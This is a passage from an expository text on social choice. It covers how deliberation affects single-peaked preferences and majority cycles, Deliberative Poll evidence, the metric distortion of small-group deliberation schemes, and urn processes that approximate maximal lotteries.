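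A ranking is single-peaked on this line if the voter likes options less the further they lie from the favourite. Four of the six possible rankings are single-peaked: coal, gas, wind; wind, gas, coal; gas, coal, wind; and gas, wind, coal. The other two put gas last. So with three options, a group's preferences are single-peaked if nobody ranks the middle option last. Condorcet's three-voter profile fails this test because each option is somebody's last choice.

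Duncan Black showed in 1948 why such a line prevents majority cycles. Suppose three of seven voters favour coal, two gas and two wind. If they are ordered from coal to gas to wind, the fourth is the median voter, who favours gas. Gas beats coal by four to three because the supporters of wind prefer gas to coal, and it beats wind by five to two because the supporters of coal prefer gas to wind.

The argument works for any odd number of voters and any number of options. The median voter and everyone to their right prefer the median voter's favourite to any option on its left, and together they are a majority. Likewise, a majority prefers it to any option on its right, so it is a Condorcet winner. If we remove it, the remaining preferences still fit the line, so there is a new Condorcet winner, which takes second place. Repeating this gives a complete ranking without a cycle.

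If only single-peaked profiles can occur, majority voting therefore meets all of Arrow's conditions except unrestricted domain. Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that it is also strategy-proof in this case. A supporter of coal can't pull the result towards coal by exaggerating, because the median voter stays the same. They can shift the median only by claiming a favourite on the far side of it, which would move the result away from coal.

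These guarantees require every voter to fit the same line. If only most of them do, a cycle is unlikely but still possible. *Two Concepts of Agreement* (List, 2002) cites earlier work which found that majority preferences are likely to be consistent if 75% of voters, or even fewer, fit one line.

### Agreeing on what the question is

Some advocates of public debate hoped for more than this. Jon Elster summed up their view in 1986: rational discussion would tend to produce unanimous preferences, so nobody would need to count votes. Few real groups get that far. In 2003, John Dryzek and Christian List defended a more modest hope, that discussion can lead people to agree on what they are disagreeing about. List calls this agreement at a meta-level, or meta-agreement, and divides the process into three steps:

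1. People come to see the decision as a choice along one dimension, such as low cost against a clean environment.
2. They agree on where each option lies along it.
3. Each person settles on a favourite position and ranks the options by their distance from it.

Someone who cares mainly about cost and someone who cares mainly about pollution would still want different power stations. But neither would rank gas last, so their preferences would be single-peaked.

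Dryzek and List named four ways discussion can change people's minds, and List describes them in his later review. Discussion gives people information, exposes contradictions in their views and consequences they had overlooked, makes them consider which reasons they could defend in public, and puts them in a social situation where they have to relate to others.

List thinks the second and third steps are fairly easy, since they depend on facts and consistent thinking. The first is much harder, because it requires people to agree on which values matter. The political scientist William Riker thought majority cycles made the idea of a popular will meaningless. He accepted that a shared dimension would prevent these cycles, but he expected discussion to produce one only on minor issues.

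### How a Deliberative Poll works

James Fishkin and colleagues developed the Deliberative Poll to find out what the public would think if it had more time and information. It normally involves between 130 and 350 people and runs as follows:

1. The organisers interview a random sample of the public about a policy issue and invite them to a weekend event.
2. Those who accept receive briefing materials with arguments for and against each option.
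3. At the event, the organisers assign people to small groups at random. Trained moderators make sure that everyone takes part and that the group considers all sides, but don't push it towards agreement.
4. The groups write questions for panels of competing experts or policy makers, who answer them in front of all the participants.
5. At the end, the participants answer the questions from the first interview again.

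If participants rank the options when polled before and after the event, researchers can work out how each pairwise majority vote would have gone each time. The participants normally make no joint decision, and the organisers discourage shows of hands.

### Thirteen issues, before and after

List, Fishkin and two co-authors used nine of these polls to test whether discussion brings preferences closer to single-peaked. Electricity companies in Texas commissioned six of the polls, which asked how to meet the demand for power. Three of those six also asked about broader goals, such as low costs or a clean environment. The other three polls were about Australia's head of state, the British monarchy, and two local issues in New Haven, Connecticut: the future of the airport and whether nearby towns should share tax revenue.

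Their measure is the largest share of participants whose rankings all fit a single line. Suppose five people rank coal, gas and wind. Four of them each hold a different one of the four rankings that are single-peaked on the line from coal through gas to wind. The fifth ranks coal first, wind second and gas last, which doesn't fit that line, so the measure is 80%.

If no voter ranks options as tied, the largest share of voters whose rankings fit a single arrangement of the options along a line can't fall to zero. With k options, each line fits 2ᵏ⁻¹ of the k! possible rankings, so at least one line must fit at least that share of the voters. This minimum is 67% for three options, 33% for four and 13% for five.

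| Issue | Number of options | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity policies, average of six polls | 4 | 48% | 60% |
| Electricity goals, average of three polls | 4 or 5 | 31% | 42% |
| New Haven tax revenue | 4 | 52% | 80% |
| New Haven airport | 3 | 77% | 81% |
| Australian head of state | 3 | 83% | 78% |
| British monarchy | 3 | 65% | 65% |

The average increase across all thirteen issues was 10 percentage points. It was 14 points for the seven issues that had received little public attention (the electricity policies and the New Haven tax revenue), 12 points for the electricity goals, and slightly negative for the three well-known issues. The pattern remains when List and colleagues adjust for the different minimums.

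Their explanation is that people have already discussed well-known issues, so a weekend of discussion adds little. This fits the British case poorly, because preferences there had plenty of room to become more orderly by this measure but did not. The British figure of 65% is slightly below the minimum for strict rankings, which is possible only because some participants were indifferent between options.

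Some of the increases may also have occurred simply because more people had a clear first choice. In one Texas poll, 149 of 232 participants had one before the weekend and 224 had one afterwards. The number who fit the best line rose by only 35, from 94 to 129, so people who previously had no clear first choice could account for all of that increase. They can't account for the large increase on tax revenue, where 38 more people fit the line but only ten more had a first choice.

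Growing agreement on the answer doesn't explain the results. List and colleagues found that people's first choices became more concentrated on only four of the thirteen issues, and less concentrated on average. In the Texas poll just described, 69% of those with a first choice initially wanted new wind or solar plants. After the weekend, 51% preferred energy conservation and 29% wind or solar.

All thirteen issues had a Condorcet winner both before and after discussion, so the polls offer no example of discussion removing a cycle. This fits several studies cited in List's review, which found cycles to be rare in practice even without organised discussion. Discussion did change the winner on eight of the thirteen issues. In Australia, participants switched from preferring a directly elected president to preferring one appointed by parliament. Researchers also re-interviewed 227 people who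 had given the first interview but did not attend the discussion, and this group still preferred direct election.

List and colleagues see a further benefit in single-peaked preferences. The winner is the median voter's favourite on a dimension that people recognise, so voters can regard a majority decision as a compromise.

### What people learned

People might fit a line without understanding the issue, by copying the rankings of politicians they like. To test this, List and colleagues divided the participants by how many factual questions they answered correctly at the end, which they could do for ten of the issues. The measure rose by an average of 15 points among the better-informed participants and 5 points among the others.

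The gap was widest on the well-known issues. In the Australian poll, the measure rose from 79% to 88% among the better informed and fell from 86% to 68% among the rest. It fell partly because the best-fitting line changed during the weekend, so people who kept rankings that suited the old line no longer counted toward the measure.

This supports the idea that learning matters, but nobody assigned participants to learn more or less. Those who finished well informed may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as how carefully they think about politics.

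Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, used random assignment to isolate the effect of the discussions. At the 2002 New Haven poll, eight small groups discussed the airport on Saturday morning and tax revenue in the afternoon, and another eight did the reverse. Everyone filled in the questionnaire between the two sessions and again at the end. By the time of the midpoint questionnaire, all of them had read the same briefing materials and had the same time to talk to friends and family, so the main difference between the groups was which issue they had just discussed.

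On tax revenue, the share who fit the best line changed as follows:

| Groups | From the first interview to the end of the morning session | From then to the end of the weekend |
|---|---|---|
| Discussed tax revenue first | +21 points | −2 points |
| Discussed the airport first | +7 points | +21 points |

In both cases, the large increase came when the groups discussed the issue. According to the version published in 2010, the Condorcet winner changed in the same intervals, from state encouragement of revenue sharing among towns to voluntary agreements between them. Knowledge followed a similar pattern. By the end of the morning, correct answers on tax revenue had risen by 40 points in the groups that had discussed it and by 6 points in the others.

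The discussions made little difference to opinions on the airport. Farrar and colleagues also point to prior public attention as a possible reason, because the region's main newspaper had run 74 articles about the airport expansion in the previous year and had mentioned revenue sharing only seven times. With only two issues, however, they can't separate the effect of attention from the effects of other differences, such as the number of options.

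### The trouble with a single dimension

Many decisions don't reduce to one dimension. A power station may also affect jobs, or how much a region depends on imported fuel. If voters weigh two or more considerations independently, the cycles of McKelvey's theorem can return.

*On the elusive notion of meta-agreement* (Ottonelli and Porello, 2012) questions whether meta-agreement is as modest a goal as it seems. *Modelling Meta-Agreement through Deliberation* (Sahrani, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, summarises the argument as follows. The two ends of the dimension must stand for opposed values with mutually exclusive justifications. If some voters accept both justifications, they may start to value a balance between the two for its own sake, which adds a second dimension. Everybody also has to understand the dimension, and each option's position on it, in the same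 way. Meta-agreement would therefore require people who can't agree on an answer to agree unanimously on several other things.

One reply is that preventing cycles requires less than single-peaked preferences. Amartya Sen showed that cycles cannot occur if every set of three options includes one that nobody ranks first among the three, one that nobody ranks second, or one that nobody ranks last. Voters do not need to share a dimension. But List acknowledges that it is harder to explain why discussion would produce this pattern.

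### How discussion can create a cycle

*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation* (Rafiee Rad and Roy, 2021) simulates discussions among rational agents and finds that the discussions can create cycles as well as prevent them. In the model, each agent starts with a ranking of the options. The agents take turns announcing their rankings, and after each announcement the others may move their own rankings towards the speaker's.

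How far they move depends on their bias b, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly they hold on to their own opinion. An agent with ranking r who hears a ranking s adopts the ranking x, lying between the two, that minimises

√(b × d(r, x)² + (1 − b) × d(s, x)²),

where d measures the distance between two rankings. One way to measure it is to count the pairs of options that the two rankings put in a different order.

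Three agents who all have a bias of 0.8 and allow no ties show how a cycle can arise.

| Agent | Ranking before | Ranking after agent 2 speaks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c | a, b, c |
| 2 | b, c, a | b, c, a |
| 3 | a, c, b | c, a, b |

At first, a is the Condorcet winner. Agent 2's ranking is the reverse of agent 3's, so they differ on all three pairs. If agent 3 doesn't move, the sum under the square root is 0.2 × 3² = 1.8. Moving by one pair lowers it to 0.8 × 1² + 0.2 × 2² = 1.6, and moving further raises it. Agent 3 can move by one pair in two equally good ways, one of which leads to c, a, b and produces Condorcet's profile.

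The discussion can't get out of the cycle again. Each agent now differs from the others on two pairs. Staying gives 0.2 × 2² = 0.8, while moving by one pair gives 0.8 × 1² + 0.2 × 1² = 1, so nobody moves. With this much bias, agents move only in response to people who disagree with them on every pair.

Sahrani repeated the simulations with three ways of measuring distance. When the bias was below 0.73, no cycles remained after the discussion with any of them. Between 0.73 and 0.85, discussion using the measure that counts pairs could create cycles in profiles that had none.

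Less biased agents did develop more orderly preferences. But Rafiee Rad and Roy argue that if people may rank options as tied, the relevant pattern is single-plateaued rather than single-peaked preferences. A voter with single-plateaued preferences can have several equally good favourites next to each other on the line. They also argue that the case for meta-agreement does not carry over to single-plateaued preferences. In their model, this pattern arises even though the agents only exchange rankings and never discuss what the options have in common. The lack of such discussion also limits what the model can show about deliberation in which people give reasons.

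An earlier simulation, *Nature and statistics of majority rankings in a dynamical model of preference aggregation* (2007), points to a similar danger. Its agents adjust their rankings to those of a majority of like-minded neighbours. If they listen only to others with rankings very close to their own, cycles are as common as without discussion. Listening to a wider range of agents makes cycles rarer, but some of the original rankings disappear from the group.

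The order of speakers matters too. Rafiee Rad, Braun and Roy (2024) show in *Anchoring as a Structural Bias of Deliberation* that early speakers can influence the outcome more than later ones, even among fully rational agents. A chair who chooses the first speaker may therefore have some of the power that an agenda setter has over a series of votes.

### An impossibility theorem for discussion

In 2011 List proved a theorem about discussion that resembles Arrow's. It treats a discussion as a function that takes everybody's rankings beforehand and returns everybody's rankings afterwards. List's review gives five conditions that one might want such a function to meet:

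- It works for every possible profile.
- Everybody ends up with a proper ranking.
- If everybody starts with the same ranking, they keep it.
- Each person's initial ranking makes a difference to their final one in at least some cases.
- People's final preferences between two options depend only on the group's initial preferences between those two.

With three or more options, the only function that meets all five is the one under which nobody ever changes their mind.

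A version of the theorem also applies to judgements about whether statements are true. Suppose three judges have to decide whether a defendant did something, whether a contract prohibited it, and whether the defendant is therefore liable.

| Judge | Did it | Contract prohibited it | Liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

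If each judge deferred to the majority on every question, all three would end up with the contradictory opinion in the last row, although each began with a consistent one.

List suggests giving up the last condition. People reasonably change their minds about coal and gas after hearing what others think about wind, and a shared dimension could hardly emerge if they didn't. Without that condition, however, participants may gain by misrepresenting their views, since what they say about one option can affect opinions about other options.

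A jury example from David Austen-Smith and Timothy Feddersen shows how this might happen. Each of three jurors has private evidence that points to guilt or innocence. Two of them will convict only if all three pieces of evidence point to guilt, while the third needs only one. Conviction must be unanimous. The third juror's report can change the verdict only if the other two both have evidence of guilt, and in that case the third juror wants a conviction. The third juror therefore does better to report evidence of guilt, even if their own evidence points to innocence.

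Jurors have less reason to lie if they all want the same verdict once they know the facts. Majority rule can also make honesty worthwhile when jurors are unsure of each other's standards. Participants in a Deliberative Poll usually decide nothing, so they have little to gain from lying. If a binding vote followed, they would have more reason to lie, and the polls' results might not apply.

### Pressure within small groups

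Critics also worry that people in a discussion may conform to the group, drift towards a more extreme version of what most members already believed, or defer to those with higher status. In *Deliberative Distortions*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues looked for all three effects in 21 Deliberative Polls with 372 small groups and 5,736 participants. They counted each group once for every issue it discussed, which gave 2,601 cases, and placed opinions on a scale from 0 to 1.

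| Effect | How often it occurred | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Homogenization: opinions within the group move closer together | 60% | Standard deviation fell by 0.013 |
| Polarization: the group's average moves towards the nearer extreme | 45% | 0.022 away from the extreme |
| Domination: the group's average moves towards the initial view of men, or of better-educated or richer members | 45–49% | Between 0.015 away and 0.008 towards |

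If discussion had no systematic effect, each figure in the middle column would be about 50%. The figures therefore show that groups became slightly more uniform and, on average, slightly more moderate, and that they didn't generally move towards the views of their advantaged members. The average participant's opinion still moved by 0.2, a fifth of the scale.

"Domination" here refers only to changes of opinion, so a group in which men did most of the talking would count as dominated only if its average opinion moved towards theirs. Fishkin co-authored this study and the two on single-peaked preferences, so much of the favourable evidence comes from people who helped to develop the method.

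Luskin and colleagues expect more distortion than in Deliberative Polls when groups have to reach a consensus, when people declare their positions in public, or when the members are alike. Cass Sunstein found that discussion often makes like-minded groups more extreme. This would make the winner less likely to be a compromise, but it need not produce cycles, because people at opposite ends of a line can still have single-peaked preferences.

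Random samples and mixed groups are hard to arrange on a larger scale. Even in New Haven, where participants received $200 each, only 133 of the 1,032 people interviewed came to the event, and they were somewhat better educated than those who stayed away. Bruce Ackerman and Fishkin have proposed a national "deliberation day" to involve the whole electorate. List considers it an open question whether discussion would have the same effect at that scale.

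## Small-group discussions combined into one result

A discussion can improve a decision without changing anyone's mind if it reveals how strongly people feel. Computer scientists have made this claim precise by modelling disagreement as distance and proving how much worse a group's choice can be than the best one.

### What rankings leave out

Suppose 100 people must choose between two sites for a library, A and B, which are two kilometres apart. Everyone wants the library close to home. Fifty people live at B, and the other fifty live just on A's side of the midpoint between the sites. The vote is a 50–50 tie, even though people live about 0.5 kilometres from B on average and about 1.5 kilometres from A.

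| Site | Distance for the 50 at B | Distance for the 50 near the midpoint | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 km | about 50 km | about 150 km |
| B | 0 km | about 50 km | about 50 km |

If the tie-break picks A, people travel three times as far as necessary. A different tie-break doesn't solve the problem, because the ballots would look the same if fifty people lived at A and the rest lived near the midpoint, slightly closer to B. A deterministic rule that uses only rankings must pick the same site in both cases, and in one of them the total distance is almost three times the minimum.

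Metric distortion generalises this example. Voters and options are points in a space, and each voter ranks the options from nearest to furthest. The distances must obey the triangle inequality, so a detour is never shorter than the direct route. A rule's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the voters' total distance to the option it chooses to their total distance to the best option. A rule that always chose the best option would have a distortion of 1, but the library example shows that no deterministic rule based on rankings can guarantee less than 3.

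*Distortion in Online Voting* (Ghasemi, Seddighin and Seddighin, 2026) traces how researchers reached that limit. The Copeland rule has a distortion of 5, and later rules lowered this to 4.24 and then to 3. Lotteries do better on average. A coin toss between the two library sites gives an expected total of 100 km, or twice the minimum. With more options, no lottery based on rankings can guarantee a distortion below about 2.11, and the best known one achieves about 2.14.

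Extra rounds can make distortion worse. Ghasemi and colleagues prove that if options arrive one at a time and the group can never return to a rejected one, no deterministic rule can guarantee a distortion below √13, or about 3.61. Electing a Condorcet winner doesn't guarantee a distortion below 3 either, according to *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (2026). In the library vote, if one person moved from B to the midpoint, A would win by 51 to 49 even though the voters' total distance to A would be nearly three times their total distance to B.

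A formula in *Metric Distortion with Preference Intensities* (2026) implies that the lower bound on distortion for deterministic rules rises back towards 3 as the number of options grows, even if every voter has to mark which of their preferences are strong.

### Bargaining in pairs

Discussion can also produce options that were never on the ballot. Fain, Goel and colleagues (2017), in *Sequential Deliberation for Social Choice*, give the example of a university that asks students how to improve the campus. A vote among a new gym, a new library and a new student centre could miss a mixture of smaller projects that more people would like. They propose the following procedure:

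1. One person's favourite plan serves as the first fallback.
2. The organisers draw two people at random, who may agree on any plan. If they can't agree, the fallback stands.
3. The result becomes the fallback for the next random pair.
4. After a set number of rounds, the latest result is final.

The analysis assumes that each pair reaches the Nash bargaining solution, the plan that maximises the product of the two people's gains over the fallback. The strongest results hold when the possible plans form a median graph, where any three points have exactly one point that lies on a shortest path between every two of them. Lines, trees and grids have this property, and so do plans made up of separate yes-or-no questions.

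For yes-or-no questions, the pair's plan is the majority position on each question among the two people and the fallback. The fallback's position changes only when both people disagree with it. Suppose 30 of 100 people want a gym. Both members of a pair want it 9% of the time and both oppose it 49% of the time, so in the long run the plan includes a gym 9/(9 + 49), or 15.5%, of the time. Leaving it out disappoints 30 people and including it disappoints 70, so the plan disappoints about 36 people on average, 1.21 times the minimum of 30. Drawing one person's ballot at random would disappoint 42 on average.

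This is close to the worst case, since Fain and colleagues prove that long-run distortion on a median graph never exceeds 1.208. Nine rounds are enough to bring distortion below 1.22, so at most 20 people need to take part, however large the population. Stopping after one bargain can leave distortion at 1.316 or more.

The final plan is also Pareto-efficient, meaning that no other plan would be better for someone and worse for nobody. If people report their favourite plans to a platform that calculates the median, reporting honestly is an equilibrium at every stage, even when people consider later rounds.

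These guarantees depend on a restriction similar to single-peaked preferences. A median graph always has a Condorcet winner, which is the option with the smallest total distance. If the university could list all the yes-or-no questions in advance, a separate majority vote on each would find the best plan and do better than bargaining. Sequential deliberation is useful when nobody can write that list.

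In spaces that aren't median graphs, the guarantee weakens to three times the minimum total distance. Suppose everyone is at distance 1 from a common compromise, but every two people also have a private deal at distance 0.99 from both of them and nearly 3 from everyone else. Each pair will choose its private deal, so the total distance will be almost three times the minimum. Fain and colleagues regard this example as contrived, and prove a bound of 4/3 for one budgeting model that isn't a median graph.

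A random ballot also has a distortion just below 3, but sequential deliberation is much less likely to produce an extreme result. If 99 people live in one place and one person lives in another, a random ballot picks the lone person's location 1% of the time, which makes the total distance 99 times the minimum. Sequential deliberation picks that location only about 0.01% of the time in the long run.

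### Groups of three, two options at a time

Private deals can also lead larger groups to poor results. Goel, Goyal and Munagala (2025) show in *Metric Distortion of Small-group Deliberation* that if groups of any fixed size choose their favourite from all the options, distortion can't fall below 3. They therefore have each group compare only two options at a time. Many random groups vote on each pair, and the option that more groups prefer wins. The Copeland rule then selects the option that wins the most pairs.

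In the main model, a group chooses the option with the smaller total distance to its members. The idea is that someone who cares strongly can persuade others who are almost indifferent. In the library example, a group of three picks site A only if all three members live near the midpoint, which happens one time in eight. Site B therefore wins seven-eighths of the groups, although the individual votes were tied.

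The worst case for groups of three is less severe. Suppose fifty people live at B and fifty live half a kilometre from A. A group with one person from B and two from near A is tied, since its members would travel three kilometres in total to either site. If ties go to A, half of all groups choose A. The total distance for all hundred people is then 125 km instead of 75 km, a ratio of 5/3.

With more than two options, the Copeland winner may beat the best option only indirectly, by beating a third option that beats the best one. The two losses can then multiply, so the bound becomes the square of 5/3, or about 2.78, which is below the limit of 3 for deterministic rules without discussion.

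Under this scheme, groups of two are too small to guarantee that the majority's preferred option wins. Suppose 70 people live at B and 30 at A. Both members are from B in 49% of pairs, and pairs with one person from each place are tied. If ties go to A, then A wins with 51% of the pairs, although 70% of the people prefer B. With more than two options, the Copeland rule's distortion is 4.41 when people discuss in pairs, compared with 5 without discussion.

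With groups of k people, distortion exceeds 1 by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/k, however many options there are. The general proof is loose, and the bound it gives is below 3 only for groups of 33 or more. Goel and colleagues conjecture that the worst case keeps the same form as groups grow, which would put the bound for groups of five at 1.96. They favour small groups because psychology research suggests that pressure to conform begins at around five members and that conversations get worse above eight.

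### Pairing people who disagree

The example with 70 people at B goes wrong because the group reports replace the individual votes. Munagala, Ye and Zhang (2026), in *Deliberation via Matching*, count both. For every two options, they match as many opponents as possible, one from each side. Each matched pair then backs the option with the smaller total distance to its two members. An option's score is its number of individual votes plus a fixed weight for every pair that backs it. If that weight is 1, site B wins both of the examples that caused trouble before:

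| Where people live | Votes for A and B | Pairs for A and B | Scores of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 at B, 50 near the midpoint | 50, 50 | 0, 50 | 50, 100 |
| 70 at B, 30 at A (ties go to A) | 30, 70 | 30, 0 | 60, 70 |

With two options, this lowers the distortion from 3 to 2. Everyone who votes for the winner is at least half as far from the loser as the options are from each other. When two opponents back the winner, their distances from the loser add up to at least the full distance between the options. The distortion is therefore at most 2/s − 1, where s is the winner's score divided by the number of voters.

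Without discussion, a winner has at least half the votes, so s is at least 1/2 and the bound is 3. With matched pairs, s is at least 2/3. An option with 1/3 of the votes can win only if every pair backs it, which doubles its score to 2/3. An option with more votes needs fewer pairs, but it still can't win with a score below 2/3. The bound is therefore 2.

No deterministic rule can guarantee a factor better than 2 with this information. Suppose two of three voters prefer A, but each of them backs B after talking to the third. The two might live at A, with their discussions ending in ties that go to B, in which case choosing B doubles the total distance. They might instead live near the midpoint between A and B, in which case choosing A doubles it.

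With more than two options, squaring the two-option bound gives a bound of 4. To lower it to 3, Munagala and colleagues reduce the weight of each pair to about 0.73 and replace the Copeland rule. Under the new rule, a winning option A must meet one of two conditions for every other option B. Either A gets at least 36.6% of the combined score against B, or A gets at least 36.6% against some third option C that gets at least 63.4% against B.

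The proof needs only three options: the winner, the best option and a third option that links them. Munagala and colleagues show that, in the worst case, the voters who most strongly prefer the winner to the linking option also most strongly prefer the best option to the linking option. This puts the voters in a single order, which divides into at most nine blocks. Replacing the voters in a block with identical average voters leaves the case at least as bad. The remaining problem has two sets of unknowns, the block sizes and the distances, and can be solved by checking six extreme combinations of block sizes.

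A distortion of 3 only matches the best rules that use full rankings without discussion. But without discussion, rules that use only head-to-head vote counts can't guarantee a distortion below 3.11, and the best one known guarantees 3.93. The matching scheme also requires little work from each voter. In a large electorate, the organisers can use a separate random sample for each pair of options, so hardly anyone has to make more than one comparison or join more than one discussion.

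### When groups don't add up distances honestly

The bounds for groups of three and for matched opponents assume that people reveal how much they care. If the fifty people near the midpoint pretend to live at A, every discussion between two opponents is a tie, and groups of three follow the majority of their members. The result is again a 50–50 split, and A may win. If it does, the people who lied walk slightly less far, while everyone at B has to travel two kilometres.

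A sum is easier to manipulate than the median voter's position because every exaggeration changes the sum. Goel et al. and Munagala et al. both assume that participants are honest, without showing that honesty is an equilibrium. Gibbard's theorem implies that honesty can't be a dominant strategy in a deterministic version of either scheme when there are three or more possible winners.

Even honest groups may give too little weight to strong preferences. In a second model by Goel and colleagues, the outcome of each discussion is random, and each member's influence on it is proportional to the strength of their preference. The distortion is at most 2.31 for groups of three and 1.91 for groups of four, and it approaches 1 as groups grow. If influence instead grows with the square root of strength, so that someone who cares a hundred times as much has ten times the influence, the bound rises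 to 2.98 for groups of three and approaches 2 for very large groups. If strength has no effect on influence, a discussion is no better than picking one member at random.

Distortion also relies on the comparison between people that Arrow distrusted, because it treats one person's kilometre as equal to another's. The Nash bargaining solution doesn't require this comparison, but adding up everyone's distances to judge the outcome does. The triangle inequality matters too. In a different framework described by Ghasemi and colleagues, each voter divides one unit of value among the options in any way, and the worst-case loss under deterministic rules grows at least as fast as the square of the number of options.

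In these models, people don't learn anything or change their ranking of the options, although many participants in Deliberative Polls did. Munagala and colleagues argue that this simplification is reasonable if only a small sample takes part, since the rest of the electorate keeps its preferences. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they also leave out party loyalty, differences in persuasive skill, and people who join a discussion to understand others rather than to win. A persuasive member who hardly cares about the outcome could sway a group just as a passionate one could, and the group's report would not show the difference.

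## Random pairwise votes, from an urn to language-model training

A group can also do without discussion and collect preferences one comparison at a time. Brandl and Brandt (2024), in *A natural adaptive process for collective decision-making*, describe a way to do this with an urn full of balls, each of which carries the name of an option. A round goes as follows:

1. A randomly chosen voter draws two balls from the urn.
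2. The voter picks whichever of the two options they prefer. This is the group's decision for the round.
3. The voter relabels the losing ball with the name of the winning option and puts both balls back.
4. Once in a while, someone draws a ball at random and relabels it with a randomly chosen option.

The next round starts from the new mixture of balls. Voters don't have to rank all the options, and they can join, leave or change their minds at any time. Brandl and Brandt have in mind small, recurring decisions, such as where colleagues have lunch or which song a radio station plays next.

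When random proposals compete against a single current policy, a majority cycle can keep the policy changing forever. An urn can hold all the options in a cycle at once, so the mixture may settle even though the winner keeps changing.

### The mixture that the urn approaches

Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, give an example in which 100 delegates have to agree on a national budget. Leaving aside a fourth proposal for now, the delegates rank the other three like this:

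| Number of delegates | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | a | b | c |
| 20 | b | a | c |
| 45 | c | a | b |
| 10 | b | c | a |

Proposal a beats b by 70 to 30, b beats c by 55 to 45, and c beats a by 55 to 45. These results form a majority cycle, but a's victory over b is much larger than the other two.

Suppose the delegates use an urn that starts with 20 balls for each proposal. At first a gains balls, because it usually beats b and loses to c only slightly more often than it wins. As b becomes scarce, a meets it less often, and c starts to gain balls from a. Average gains and losses cancel out when there are 10 balls for a, 10 for b and 40 for c. A ball for a then meets c four times as often as it meets b, but its average gain against b is four times its average loss to c.

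These shares (1/6, 1/6 and 2/3) are the maximal lottery, which no other lottery beats in expected majority margin. Peter Fishburn studied it as a voting rule in 1984. It is also an equilibrium strategy in a simple game. Two parties each choose a proposal, and a party's payoff is the majority margin of its proposal over the other party's. A party that always chose a would lose to c, one that always chose c would lose to b, and one that always chose b would lose to a. If a party instead draws its proposal from the maximal lottery, its rival cannot gain an advantage with any choice:

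| Rival's choice | Contribution of a (chance 1/6) | Contribution of b (chance 1/6) | Contribution of c (chance 2/3) | Expected margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | −40 × 1/6 | +10 × 2/3 | 0 |
| b | +40 × 1/6 | 0 | −10 × 2/3 | 0 |
| c | −10 × 1/6 | +10 × 1/6 | 0 | 0 |

In a cycle of three options, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. The margins here add up to 60, and a beats b by 40, so c gets 40/60. In Condorcet's three-voter profile the margins are equal, so each option gets a third. With more options the calculation takes longer. A maximal lottery always exists, and there is only one if the number of voters is odd and nobody is indifferent between any two options.

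### Urn size and random relabelling

Brandl and Brandt prove that, from any starting mixture, the urn's mixture can come as close as we like to a maximal lottery in as large a share of the rounds as we like. The mutation rate, which is the probability of a random relabelling in each round, must be low enough, and the urn must be large enough for that rate. The proof approximates the urn by a smooth process with infinitely many balls and shows that this process always moves closer to a single resting point, which lies near a maximal lottery when the mutation rate is low.

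Without random relabelling, chance would eventually eliminate every option but one, and the others could never return. If relabelling is too rare for the size of the urn, one option after another fills it for a long time. Making relabelling rarer therefore improves the result only if the urn is large enough. But too much relabelling pulls the urn towards equal numbers of balls for every option.

Random relabelling also helps the urn settle. In the smooth version of the process, the mixture can circle the maximal lottery forever if the mutation rate is zero, but any positive rate makes it spiral inwards.

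Brandl and Brandt simulated two electorates of 900 voters with three options:

| | Condorcet winner | Condorcet's cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Majorities | The winner beats both rivals by 600 to 300 | Each option beats one other by 600 to 300 |
| Balls in the urn | 50 | 5,000 |
| Mutation rate | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Rounds | 1,000 | 500,000 |
| Starting mixture | Almost equal | All balls for one option |
| Result | At least 90% of the balls are for the winner from round 177 on, except in three rounds | The mixture stays near equal thirds most of the time, and its average over all rounds converges to them |

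By round 177, the first urn's run had used votes from only 160 of the 900 voters. It could have gone the same way with nine million voters, because the process depends only on what share of voters prefers each option in every pair.

However, the guarantee applies to the long run. Brandl and Brandt acknowledge that the urn may need a great many balls and rounds to come close enough to the lottery, and that until then the process may select options that everybody ranks below some other option. They can give manageable bounds on the size of the urn only when there is a Condorcet winner.

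### What the lottery preserves

If there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery chooses it with certainty, so chance plays a role only when there isn't one. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) cites a review of 37 empirical studies, which concluded that cycles probably aren't widespread. It also cites simulations with up to 30 options, in which the maximal lottery gave, on average, fewer than four options a chance of winning. A random ballot, by contrast, gives a chance to every option that anybody ranks first.

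Maximal lotteries also remain consistent when the electorate or the list of options changes. If two regions vote separately and arrive at the same lottery, a joint vote leads to that lottery too. Suppose someone submits c′, a near copy of c that every delegate ranks right next to it. Proposals a and b keep their chances of 1/6 each, and c and c′ share the remaining 2/3. Nobody can therefore help or hurt a proposal by adding variants of another.

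Brandl and colleagues prove that no rule can meet both requirements without using chance, when the requirements also specify how the copies must divide their share. Among rules that use chance, only maximal lotteries meet both, given a few mild technical conditions. The urn approximates a maximal lottery, so it has these properties only approximately. For example, a Condorcet winner wins almost every round rather than every round.

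### What the lottery gives up

The delegates may adopt c today and b tomorrow although nobody has changed their mind. This randomness may even be an advantage when choosing a lunch venue, but Brandl and colleagues expect that a lottery for the presidency of the United States would be highly controversial. A maximal lottery can also describe shares instead of chances. The delegates could spend one-sixth of the budget on a, one-sixth on b and two-thirds on c, with no randomness.

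The urn process also loses strategy-proofness. A voter who cares only about the current round should choose honestly between the two balls, because that choice decides the round. But the choice also changes the urn for later rounds. Suppose the 25 delegates who rank a over b over c picked b whenever they drew a and b. Then b would beat a by 55 to 45. Since b also beats c, it would become the Condorcet winner and take over nearly the whole urn. These delegates would get their second choice almost every time, instead of their last choice two-thirds of the time. Even one of them acting alone would lower c's long-run share from 66.7% to 65.5%.

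Gibbard's 1977 theorem implies that drawing a ballot at random was the only way to avoid this without sometimes electing an option that everybody ranks below another.

### In what sense chance gets round Arrow's theorem

Allowing lotteries is not enough to escape Arrow's theorem. Ehud Kalai and David Schmeidler showed in 1977 that the impossibility persists with four or more options if both the people and the group must compare lotteries by expected utility.

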